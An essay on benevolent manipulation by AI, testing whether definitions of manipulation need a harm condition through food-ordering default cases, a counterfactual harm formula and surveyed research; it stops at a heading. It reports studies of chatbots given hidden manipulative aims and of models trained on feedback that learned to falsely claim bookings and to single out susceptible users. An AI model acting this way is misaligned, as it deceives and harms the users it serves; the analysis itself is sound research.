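# Benevolent manipulation by AI and the harm condition in definitions of manipulation

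## Manipulation, harm and four test cases

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither force nor honest argument. Salespeople, parents and politicians practise it, and AI systems can too, now that people ask them for advice about money, health and love. Most worry about AI manipulation concerns people who end up worse off, but a system can also exploit someone's bias or play on their feelings and leave them as well off as before, or better off. *Benevolent manipulation* is influence that works by manipulative means and is intended to benefit its target, or does benefit them. Some definitions of manipulation allow for this, and others rule it out.

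*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) reports an experiment that nearly isolates the problem. In it, 1,035 people discussed an everyday question with a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Some participants got a neutral assistant. For the others, the researchers gave the chatbot an aim, told it never to reveal that aim, and offered it a few tactics at each turn from a list that includes guilt, flattery and defaults. The aim was sometimes harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot, and sometimes prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The rest of the instructions were the same in both cases.

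So the same technique can push a person toward a worse choice or a better one. If manipulation requires harm, only the chatbot with the harmful aim was manipulative, but if it depends on how the influence works, both chatbots were. Two trained annotators scored a small sample of the conversations for manipulation, and their scores almost perfectly separated those with a hidden aim, harmful or prosocial, from the neutral ones. This result is only suggestive, because the two annotators gave a conversation the same score about a third of the time.

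### Kinds of influence

*Rational persuasion* is influence by honest and relevant reasons, which the other person can check and reject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reproduce a good example. A participant in a study believed that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel, and so could not have brought down the World Trade Center. The language model GPT-4 replied that steel does not have to melt, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, which the participant could look up.

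*Coercion* forces someone's choice by restricting their options or attaching a threat to them, as when an employer docks the pay of anyone who skips the company exercise programme. *Deception* is deliberately causing a false belief, as when a waiter tells a customer that the burger has sold out when it hasn't. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation and coercion as separate, which is a common way to classify them.

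A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or significantly changing incentives. A surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, may get more of them to agree to it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes the default nudge, the kind that matters most below, as preselecting one option so that it takes effect unless the person actively chooses otherwise. Some accounts also define nudges by their good purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, explains them as influences meant to get people to make better choices. Under the definition used here, a nudge can steer people toward any option, including a worse one.

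Nudges often work because of *bounded rationality*, the limits of attention, memory, computation and self-control that make people's choices differ from those of an ideal reasoner. Someone with ten minutes for lunch will pick a dish that looks fine rather than compare all sixty on the menu. This is sensible, but it gives whoever arranges the menu some control over what that person eats.

Manipulation is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues describe it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and add that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. The harm question, however, depends on which of two kinds of clause a definition contains.

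A *mechanism condition* identifies manipulation by how the influence works, whatever its result. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. The user doesn't have to lose anything for this to count as manipulation. Other mechanism conditions identify manipulation by whether the influence exploits a bias or, more generally, *bypasses agency*, meaning that it changes what someone thinks or does without engaging their capacity to respond to reasons, or while impairing that capacity.

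A *harm condition* says that influence is manipulation only if it harms its target, or is likely to. The European Union's AI Act has a clause of this type. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, its Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. (Strictly, that is a condition on a ban and not on the use of a word, but it sorts cases in the same way.)

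Harm alone can't define manipulation, because every mugging would then count as manipulation. A definition with a harm condition therefore also needs a condition on how the influence works, and the unresolved dispute is over whether that second condition is enough by itself.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Two people might agree that a meal app may preselect healthy food but disagree about whether this is manipulation. One says it isn't, because it does the customer no harm, while the other says it is manipulation, but of an acceptable kind. They disagree about which forms of influence are manipulative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question. The evaluation question, about when and why manipulation is wrong, is separate.

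Philosophers have long separated the question of what manipulation is from the question of whether it is wrong. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) distinguished the puzzle of what unites the very different acts people call manipulation from the puzzle of what makes the non-deceptive ones wrong. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, likewise expects a theory of manipulation to settle both what the word means and the moral status of manipulation. Shen and colleagues apply this separation to AI research. Their taxonomy classifies an influence as manipulation or not before classifying that manipulation as right or wrong, so they could run an experiment with a "prosocial" manipulator without regarding the phrase as a contradiction.

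A harm condition makes harm part of the answer to the identification question, which asks whether an act is manipulation. A definition can also leave harm out, and harm can then be treated as one of the things that make manipulation wrong, or worse. Much of the argument about benevolent manipulation is over which of these roles harm should have.

The two questions constrain each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. Then dressing up for a job interview is wrong, because smart clothes aren't an argument that the candidate will be a good employee. Hardly anyone would accept that, so at least one of the two answers has to change.

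A more drastic way of joining the questions is to define manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful homicide. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such moralised definitions because he thinks it better to identify the objective facts that give reasons for condemning a situation, and a word that already contains the condemnation does not identify any. A harm condition does not directly raise this problem, since one can find out whether someone lost money or got ill before passing moral judgement. However, it excludes harmless cases from the definition, so anyone who objects to them has to object to them as something other than manipulation.

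"Wrong" also needs some care. An act is *pro tanto wrong* if it is wrong in one respect, so that there is a reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. The encyclopedia's example is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. There are at least three things to say about the interrogator:

- Manipulation is absolutely wrong, so the interrogator should not have done it, even at the price of the explosion.
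- It is pro tanto wrong. The lives saved outweigh the wrong, but if an equally decent and effective method without manipulation was available, the interrogator should have used that.
- It is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it which circumstances can cancel. Here they cancel it, and no reason remains to prefer another method.

According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers hold the absolute view. The other two views both permit the interrogation, but they differ when someone could have got the same good result by honest means, as the makers of an app that encourages its users to eat vegetables nearly always could. Calling an influence manipulation, or even pro tanto wrong, therefore does not imply that nobody should use it.

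### The four cases

The first three cases involve a food-ordering assistant. The News International's *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent* (2026) describes an existing one. A customer texts it what they are craving, and it searches local restaurants and their menus and builds a suggested cart. The initial contents of that cart are, in effect, a default.

In every test case, the assistant tells the user nothing false, every dish on the menu stays available at its normal price, and the user can swap dishes with a single tap.

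**The lunch default.** An office worker texts the assistant that she wants lunch from the place downstairs. She would enjoy either the lentil bowl or the double burger. The bowl is healthier, and on reflection she would say it is better for her. The assistant puts the bowl in the cart without arguing for it or mentioning health. It relies on inertia, the tendency of busy people to leave things as they are. She confirms the order and eats the bowl. Had the cart been empty, she would have picked the burger.

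**The reversed default.** Everything is as before, except that the burger is in the cart. She confirms the order and eats the burger. This time she would have picked the bowl if the cart had been empty. The assistant uses the same technique on the same weakness, and as a result she gets the worse meal. The case does not specify why the assistant favours the burger. The restaurant may pay a commission on it, or the assistant may have a poor model of what is good for her.

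**The two equal dishes.** Now she is choosing between a chickpea curry and a spinach curry. They cost the same, she likes them equally, and neither is healthier. On her own, she would have ordered the spinach. The restaurant has too many chickpeas, so the assistant puts the chickpea curry in the cart, and she eats it. The restaurant benefits slightly. This is *welfare-neutral influence*, which changes what a person chooses without leaving them better or worse off.

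For readers who find that case too contrived, Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* includes an old story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped toward the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. This seems to be manipulation, even though it is not obvious that Skinner was any worse off in the hallway.

**The running coach.** A woman uses a running app to plan three runs a week until spring. One rainy day, she decides to stay in. The app sends her a message, written to make her feel guilty, about the promise she made to herself and how she will feel if she breaks it. She feels guilty and goes for the run.

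In the coaching case, the user chose and stated her goal, whereas the lunch customer never told the assistant that she wanted to eat better. The runner can also see the message that pressures her and can probably tell what it is for, while someone who accepts a prefilled cart may never notice that anything influenced her. So two mechanism conditions that classify the lunch cases the same way could classify the running case differently, if one requires hidden influence and the other requires exploited emotions.

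### Meant to help, and helping

The definition of benevolent manipulation requires that the influence either is intended to benefit its target or does benefit them. Either condition can be met without the other.

Good intentions can fail to produce a benefit. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports on a study that added two language-model features to a chatbot that gives people tailored feedback on their food diaries. One feature rephrased the chatbot's messages and the other offered nutritional counselling. They had little or no effect on anything the researchers measured. The features weren't manipulative, but manipulative help can also fail to benefit people, or even harm them. For example, the lunch default could harm a customer who is recovering from an eating disorder by selecting a light meal for her, even if the intention is good.

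A person can also benefit without anyone intending it. Suppose the restaurant pays a commission on the lentil bowl, and the assistant preselects it for that reason alone. The customer eats the same meal as in the lunch default and is equally well off, so the two cases differ only in the assistant's motive.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, distinguishes malign from benign influence by its aim. Malign influence aims to harm the user in some way, while benign or paternalistic influence seeks a good end, such as healthier behaviour, but may still use manipulative means. A harm condition instead classifies cases by what happens to the person or what was likely to happen. The well-meant meal that sets back a recovering patient is benign by Klenk's test but can still satisfy a harm condition. The commission on the lentil bowl raises the opposite difficulty because it involves no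 good intention and no harm.

Whether an influence is neutral or actually beneficial depends on its effects. An influence can't both benefit someone overall and leave them no better or worse off, but a well-meant influence can have either result, or do harm overall. If the assistant had picked the chickpea curry because it mistakenly believed the dish was healthier, its influence would have been both well meant and welfare-neutral.

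With AI systems it is often unclear whose intention is in question. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues it was clear, because the researchers had written the hidden aim into the chatbot's instructions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever produces more of some target behaviour. The running coach could use such an algorithm. The developer wants healthier users, the company wants them to open the app every day, and the algorithm keeps the guilt-inducing message because people who received it opened the app more often. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to make users feel guilty. Whether the message was "meant to benefit" the runner depends on whether one looks at the developer's purpose, the company's, or the quantity the algorithm was maximising, but whether the run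 did her any good is the same in each case.

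## How formal definitions use harm, and which cases they miss

To test an AI system for manipulation, researchers need a definition they can apply to a transcript, a simulation or a mathematical model. Several such definitions have no condition on whether the target ends up better or worse off. Others require that the system or its owner gains something, which is easy to mistake for a harm condition, but they can gain without the target losing. A definition that does require a loss needs a baseline to compare the target's situation with, and the choice of baseline can change whether the lunch default counts as manipulation.

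### What the definitions require

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and sorted their ingredients into four "axes":

- *Incentives*: the system gets more reward in training if it influences people.
- *Intent*: the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of planning how that influence will serve an objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want.
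- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Carroll and colleagues did not combine the four into a definition of their own. They think covertness is probably necessary, since they regard influence as persuasion when the person knows about it and accepts it. They are less sure that harm is necessary. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations, because people tend to leave forms as they are. Carroll and colleagues think such nudges might be beneficial manipulations. They also worry that any line between harmful and harmless influence will depend on contested values.

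Incentives are easier to formalise than intent. Researchers draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show how a system's decisions affect the world and thereby the quantity the system maximises. If a path runs from a decision through some variable to that quantity, the system has an incentive to control the variable. Suppose the food assistant's training rewards it for every cart a customer confirms. A path runs from the contents of the cart, through the customer's order, to the reward, so the assistant has an incentive to influence what she orders. The arrows are the same whether the assistant preselects the lentil bowl or the burger, so incentives alone can't distinguish the lunch default from the reversed default.

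Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine an incentive with a mechanism condition. Under their definition, a language model's message is manipulative if the human responds to it in a way that benefits the model, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

- The message bypassed the human's rational deliberation.
- The human has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief.
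- The human is under pressure, because the model imposes a cost for not doing what it says.

"Benefits the model" has a technical meaning here, such as a higher reward in training, and the condition distinguishes manipulation from random error. The definition doesn't require the human to lose anything or the model to intend anything. Kenton and colleagues accept that it may cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, because they would rather know about such influence even when it helps people.

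If training rewards the running app whenever the user opens it, the guilt-inducing message probably meets this definition, no matter how much the run benefits her. Kenton and colleagues give guilt-tripping as an example. The lunch default is harder to classify. The assistant gets its reward, but whether relying on a busy person's inertia bypasses her deliberation depends on what counts as bypassing, which Kenton and colleagues concede isn't clear.

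Carroll and colleagues describe the three reasons in that definition as "specific notions of harm". This is an odd reading, since Kenton and colleagues explicitly include behaviour that is not to the human's detriment. It makes sense only if bypassing someone's deliberation itself harms them. That would be *process harm*, which lies in how an influence works on a decision, whatever the decision leads to. The formulas below measure *outcome harm*, which lies in the results of the influence, such as lost money or a worse lunch.

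More recent definitions also don't require a loss. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations with language models, defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation to steer someone toward the manipulator's goals. It cites Carroll and colleagues for this definition but leaves out their harm axis. Because the definition requires covertness, the running coach, whose message is in plain view, might not count as a manipulator under *CogManip*, though it probably does under the definition of Kenton and colleagues.

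Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation a harmful subset of persuasion and use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, but their definition has no harm condition. It describes a process in which someone influences a decision by deliberately circumventing or degrading the target's capacity to reason. An influence that did this and left its target better off would fit the definition, and they would have to call it harmful manipulation.

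### Gains for someone else

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) characterises manipulation as influence that, at least typically, bypasses a person's rational capabilities. It describes as particularly salient the scenario in which this influence could be expected to produce an "asymmetry of outcomes" favouring the AI, its designers or a third party, but it doesn't require that asymmetry. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) does require it, defining manipulation by AI as influence intentionally designed to bypass reasoning and to create an asymmetry of outcomes between the actor using the AI and the targeted person.

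An asymmetry between two parties can exist without harm to either, because harm depends on how a person's outcome compares with the one they would otherwise have had. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives an example of exploitation in which someone with plenty of water sells some to a traveller dying of thirst in the desert at a very high price. The deal is lopsided, but the traveller is much better off with the water than without it.

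The same is true of the two equal dishes. The restaurant gets rid of some chickpeas and the customer gets a lunch as good as the one she would have had, so there is an asymmetry but no harm. The 2025 definition covers this case of welfare-neutral influence if the designers planned this outcome and the prefilled cart bypasses her reasoning. It could also cover the lentil bowl that earns a commission, if the restaurant gains more than she does.

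*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) makes a different comparison, between the system's reward and the user's good. It studies systems that learn what to aim for from a user's feedback, and warns that such a system might manipulate the user into giving feedback that "boosts agent reward but not user utility", which it classes as feedback tampering. This description can't serve as a definition of manipulation, because it already contains the word "manipulate".

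In the paper's toy world, a robot's reward can diverge from the user's utility. The robot moves diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and the user's utility is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The robot can get feedback from an expert or from a fool, who approves of rocks as much as diamonds. If it learns from the fool and delivers one diamond and two rocks, its reward is 3 by the fool's standard, while the user's utility is −1.

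The user loses in that example, but "not user utility" only requires that the user doesn't gain. The phrase therefore also covers influence that raises the system's reward and leaves the user exactly as well off as before. It excludes influence that benefits the user.

### A definition that does require a loss

Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, gives a much clearer harm condition for games with several players, some human and some artificial. Roughly, a player has an *influence incentive* over something if that thing would have turned out differently had the player not played its best strategy. When the incentive is over another player's action, Ward calls it a *manipulation incentive* if the influence lowers the other player's utility and a *cooperation incentive* if it leaves the other player better off.

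Suppose preselecting a dish is the assistant's best strategy in each of the lunch cases. Then the assistant has a manipulation incentive in the reversed default and a cooperation incentive in the lunch default, although the technique is the same. With the two equal dishes, it has neither incentive. If the run is good for the user, the running coach counts as cooperating with her by making her feel guilty.

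Ward's definition has no mechanism condition either. In Ward's main example, two humans each have an AI system that makes vaccines and learns its human's preferences from the human's behavior. One system can poison the other system's human, who then gives no feedback. This counts as manipulation because it influences what the victim does and lowers her utility, and a mugging would count for the same reason. The definition also excludes any benevolent manipulation that succeeds in helping.

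### Counterfactual harm

"Lower utility" needs a baseline for comparison, and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) provides one in a formula. The paper deals with decisions such as which drug to prescribe and does not propose a definition of manipulation, but such a definition could use its measure to make the harm condition precise.

They start from what philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*: an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. The alternative situation in this comparison is the *baseline*. In the formula, the harm $h$ that an action causes is

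$$h=\int_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y;\mathcal{M})\;\max\{0,\;\Delta(y^*)\}$$

where $\Delta(y^*)=U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)$ is how much better off the person would have been with the outcome $y^*$ than with what actually happened.

The other symbols have these meanings:

- $a$ is the action that the agent took, such as putting the lentil bowl in the cart.
- $x$ is the context, which the action doesn't affect, such as how busy the customer is.
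- $y$ is the actual outcome, here the meal she ate.
- $\bar a$ is the baseline action, such as leaving the cart empty. Richens and colleagues call it the "default action", which has nothing to do with defaults in the sense of preselected options.
- $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that would have followed from the baseline action, and $y^*$ is one value it might have had.
- $P$ is the probability of that alternative outcome, given everything that actually happened.
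- $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The agent's own reward doesn't enter into it.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the causal model that predicts what would have happened.

The term $\max\{0,\dots\}$ counts an alternative outcome only if the person would have been better off with it. The integral adds up these losses, weighted by probability. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

For the lunch cases, $U$ is *considered utility*, or how good an outcome is for the customer by her own informed and reflective judgement. Suppose $U$ is 10 for the healthy bowl and 7 for her usual burger. In the lunch default, she ate the bowl but would certainly have eaten the burger if the cart had started empty, so the harm is $\max\{0,\,7-10\}=0$. In the reversed default, she ate the burger but would otherwise have eaten the bowl, so the harm is $\max\{0,\,10-7\}=3$.

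### The meal example in numbers

An assistant deciding what to put in the cart doesn't know what this customer would have ordered on her own. At best it knows how often customers like her choose each meal. Suppose they choose the healthy meal from an empty cart with probability 0.3. Their expected utility is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9. If preselecting the healthy meal raises that probability to 0.8, expected utility rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, so by this calculation there is no harm. If preselecting the burger lowers the probability to 0.1, expected utility falls to 7.3, which is a harm of 0.6.

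The last two rows of the table each change one assumption, the baseline in one and the healthy meal's value to the customer in the other.

| Case | Chance of the healthy meal, baseline → actual | Expected utility, baseline → actual | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch default | 0.3 → 0.8 | 7.9 → 9.4 | 0 |
| Reversed default | 0.3 → 0.1 | 7.9 → 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Lunch default, compared with honest advice | 0.9 → 0.8 | 9.7 → 9.4 | 0.3 |
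| Lunch default, healthy meal worth only 6 | 0.3 → 0.8 | 6.7 → 6.2 | 0.5 |

In every row, the change in expected utility is the change in probability multiplied by the difference in utility between the two meals. The lunch default gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, a gain, and the reversed default gives −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, a loss. The calculation doesn't include how the assistant changed the probability, so an argument, a prefilled cart and a guilt-inducing message would all score the same if they changed the probability by the same amount.

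The amount of steering doesn't determine whether there is harm either. The lunch default changes what 50 customers in 100 eat and causes no harm, while the reversed default causes harm by changing what only 20 in 100 eat. With the two equal dishes, the difference in utility is zero, so the product is zero even if the assistant moves every customer from spinach to chickpeas. This holds for any baseline in which the customer gets one of those two curries. It is the most awkward result for someone who thinks manipulation is about control over other people's choices, because an assistant could have complete control and still cause no harm.

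The table gives net figures, however. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the baseline equals expected benefit minus expected harm. "No harm" in the first row therefore assumes that the net gain of 1.5 is all benefit, rather than a larger benefit with some harm subtracted.

Of 100 customers, 30 would choose the healthy meal from an empty cart. When the assistant preselects that meal, 20 eat the burger. If all 20 would have eaten the burger anyway, the default harmed nobody. But some people dislike a prefilled cart enough to choose the opposite of whatever is in it. If all 20 reacted this way and would have picked the healthy meal from an empty cart, the harm is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, the same as in the reversed default. The benefit is then 2.1, and the net gain is still 1.5.

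Statistics on customers' orders aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because nobody orders the same lunch from both carts. Distinguishing them requires a causal model of how customers react. Without one, the statistics can at most give a range for the harm, here from 0 to 0.6. The table assumes that no customer reacts against the default.

### Choosing a baseline

Now suppose that the assistant could have truthfully told the customer that the bowl is healthier and that she would enjoy it as much as the burger, and that 90% of customers would then have chosen it. Her expected utility would have been 9.7, and compared with that, the lunch default harms her by 0.3. The default and its effects are the same as before, and only the alternative has changed.

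Richens and colleagues choose baselines according to the purpose. They suggest measuring a medicine's harm against a placebo, and the harm of a negligent medical decision against standard clinical practice. By analogy, the right baseline for an assistant seems to be honest advice if its job is to give such advice, and an empty cart if its job is only to take orders.

The honest-advice baseline is very demanding, though, because it counts failing to help as a kind of harm. An assistant that leaves the cart empty and offers no advice gives its customers an expected utility of 7.9, which is 1.8 below the baseline. By this measure, it does six times as much harm as the lunch default. A mechanism condition would keep the empty cart from counting as manipulation, since it exploits nothing, but the empty cart would still count as more harmful than the lunch default.

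A lax baseline has the opposite effect. If rival apps all preselect the burger and their practice is the baseline, the reversed default counts as harmless, because its customers do as well as everyone else's. A company that could choose its own baseline could easily pass a harm test.

The same issue arises in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a formal model of people who delegate tasks to AI agents that may misreport their confidence for strategic reasons. The model measures a user's loss as

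$$\ell_u = 100\,\frac{W_{\text{honest}}-W_u}{W_{\text{honest}}-W_0}$$

Here $W_u$ is the welfare of user $u$, $W_{\text{honest}}$ is what it would be if the agent reported honestly, and $W_0$ is what it would be without delegation. A loss of 100% means that strategic reporting has eliminated all the welfare the user could have gained by delegating.

A naive user's loss falls from 562% to 36% as the share of able agents rises from none to all. At 562%, the user would have done better not to delegate, so there is harm on either baseline. At 36%, the agent's misreporting harms the user compared with honest reporting, but the user is still better off than without the agent, which counts as a benefit if the baseline is $W_0$.

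*The Confidence Game* also divides the loss into two parts. A sophisticated user, who knows the agent's strategy and responds to it as well as possible, can avoid the first part, called exploitation. The second part, which makes up most of the harm, is unavoidable because strategic reports carry less information than honest ones. A user can therefore be worse off than under honest reporting without being fooled, which is another reason not to treat this measure of harm as a test for manipulation.

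### When the system changes what people want

The lunch cases concern a single order. An assistant that someone uses every day may also change what she likes, which makes it less obvious what to compare her with. Carroll and colleagues discuss three proposals.

The simplest baseline is the person's *initial state*, with any significant change from it treated as harmful. By this standard, if the customer loved burgers in January and prefers lentils by June, the assistant has harmed her. But people's tastes change without any manipulation, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed.

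Carroll and other collaborators had earlier tried to allow for this by estimating *natural shifts*, the changes in preference that users would have undergone without a recommender system, so that only departures from those shifts would need explaining. But it is hard to decide what "without a recommender" means. Users might see random posts, the newest posts first, or a competitor's recommendations, or they might not use any platform. Natural shifts also aren't always benign. If someone would have become more polarised without a recommender, a system that prevented this would depart from the baseline but benefit that person.

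In the third proposal, from Farquhar and colleagues, designers specify a *delicate state*, the parts of a person that the system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. They then specify the *natural distribution* of that state, which serves as the baseline. The advantage is that designers can leave some parts of a person open to influence. A maths tutor, for example, is useless unless it changes what its students believe about maths. But somebody has to decide which parts belong in the delicate state, and Carroll and colleagues see no obvious way to do that.

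All three proposals track changes in the person, which can give strange results in the test cases. The reversed default gives the customer a worse lunch but leaves her tastes, beliefs and mood much as they were, so a comparison with a baseline made of those things may show no change. The running coach changes the user's mood on purpose. If moods are part of the delicate state, the app has interfered with something its designers meant to protect, even though she ends up healthier. Deciding whether she was harmed still requires judging whether the change was bad for her.

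*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival to the formula of Richens and colleagues. Its comparison includes a fixed level of welfare, the *default utility*. In the simplest cases, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and they would have done better had the agent acted otherwise. In the reversed default, the customer gets a meal worth 7 and would have had one worth 10. The assistant harmed her if the default utility is 8, but not if it is 6, because a burger is then a good enough lunch even though she would have had a better one. Richens and colleagues object that this definition gives counterintuitive verdicts in some cases and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. It also requires somebody to choose another number, the default utility.

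### Whose utility, and whose average

The last row of the table keeps the empty cart as the baseline but changes the customer. Perhaps lentils give her a stomach ache, so the healthy meal is worth only 6 to her. The default is just as effective as before, but it now lowers her expected utility from 6.7 to 6.2. It counts as harmful whenever the healthy meal is worth less to her than the burger, which is worth 7.

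The assistant may not know about her stomach. If it uses a utility of 10, it will calculate a gain of 1.5 when she actually lost 0.5. A harm condition is only as reliable as the estimate of the person's utility, and the company that wants to influence her will often make that estimate. Prices are not a safe substitute for it. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) presents an economic model that includes a firm with a technology for manipulating people. In the model, customers can pay low prices and still suffer real welfare losses that the prices don't reflect.

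Averages can hide the losses of such customers. Suppose the healthy meal is worth 10 to 90 customers in 100 and 6 to the other 10, and the default shifts both groups' choices equally. The average change is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.3, a gain, so an evaluator who averages before looking for losses finds no harm. Counting each customer's loss before averaging gives an expected harm of 0.05, because the 10 customers who value the meal at 6 lose 0.5 each.

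Richens and colleagues designed their formula to identify losses in that way. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first of two treatments cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so outcome statistics can't distinguish them. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1, while that of the first treatment is zero.

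A developer that measures harm separately can give it extra weight. Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from utility, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, they found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%. For the hundred lunch customers, preselecting the healthy meal for everyone remains worthwhile until $\lambda$ exceeds 26, since 26 × 0.05 = 1.3. A cautious developer could stop preselecting it for everyone without deciding whether the default counts as manipulation.

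The ten customers with the bad stomachs were unlucky, but an AI system can learn to single out the people it harms. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users it had made bookings when it hadn't, which got it an immediate thumbs-up. In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible to this kind of gaming. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved very harmfully toward them, while it treated the other 98% appropriately or much as it had before training. If each of the 98% had gained 0.1 on the meal scale and each of the 2% had lost 4, the average would still have gone up.

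## Why influence can be manipulation without harm

The lunch default harms nobody compared with an empty cart, as long as no customer reacts against it. Few philosophers would conclude from this alone that nothing is wrong with it, and several leading accounts of manipulation don't mention harm at all. Philosophers often leave harm out because of an argument about what makes manipulation wrong.

### The argument from beneficial manipulation

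The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in a few lines. Set out in steps, it is:

1. If harm to the target were the only thing that makes manipulation wrong, manipulation that benefits its target could not be even pro tanto wrong.
2. Some manipulation that benefits its target is pro tanto wrong.
3. So something other than harm to the target makes some manipulation wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject one of them.

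The "if" premise holds only if the target loses nothing, although it looks like a truism. Suppose a woman's friends trick her into entering a clinic, where she recovers from an addiction. She is much better off overall, but the trick humiliated her, and humiliation is a harm. If the trick was wrong in one respect, the humiliation might fully explain why. The argument therefore needs cases in which the target benefits and loses nothing. The lunch default is one, at least for a customer who doesn't mind prefilled carts.

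When manipulation benefits its target, the manipulator may have been lucky. Preselecting light meals for everyone will eventually harm somebody, and one could object to it for that reason even when a particular customer benefits. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a general version of this objection, the "welfarist" view that manipulation is wrong because it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own lives well with those of outsiders who probably don't. The paper contrasts this view with the Kantian complaint that manipulation insults people's dignity. On the welfarist view, the risk of harm would explain why even a harmless case seems wrong.

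To test that explanation, suppose the assistant knows as much about the customer's health and tastes as she does. If preselecting the bowl without telling her still seems objectionable, the assistant's ignorance can't be the reason. A welfarist could answer that people have learned to distrust manipulators because so many are ignorant or selfish, and that this distrust persists even when a philosopher stipulates that the manipulator is neither. That answer is reasonable, and it's hard to see how a thought experiment could rule it out.

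The premise that some beneficial manipulation is pro tanto wrong is more controversial. The encyclopedia supports it with the case of a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend plausibly did nothing wrong on balance. But if an honest way to stop her was available, it seems the friend should have preferred it, which suggests that the tactic was pro tanto wrong.

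The same test works less well for the lunch default. Honest advice about the lentil bowl seems better than silently preselecting it, but perhaps only because the customer would learn something useful for next week's lunches. A fair comparison has to hold all the consequences fixed, and then it's reasonable to have no firm view about which is better. The answer is clearer in a more serious case, where a surgeon tricks a patient into an operation that she needs and would have agreed to if told the truth. The surgeon has a reason not to trick her, even if she recovers fully and never finds out.

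Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a beneficial case that supports the opposite conclusion. A severely depressed patient struggles to make a decision that fits her considered judgement, so her doctor gets her to make it by wording the options to exploit a framing bias. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her and that this isn't even pro tanto wrong, for two reasons taken together: the patient is not responsive enough to reasons, and the doctor is steering her toward something she has good reason to do from her own point of view. The lunch customer also has good reason, from her own point of view, to eat the bowl. However, she is busy rather than ill, and one sentence about health might have persuaded her, so Gorin's exemption doesn't obviously extend to her.

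In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen objects much more broadly that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and that manipulation is a "social lubricant" which helps people cooperate and understand each other. If Cohen is right, manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong. But the argument requires only that *some* beneficial manipulation is pro tanto wrong, and one can agree with Cohen and still object to the surgeon's trick because it is deceptive. Rejecting the premise means holding that no beneficial manipulation is wrong in any respect, and according to the encyclopedia, few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target.

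### Harmless trespass

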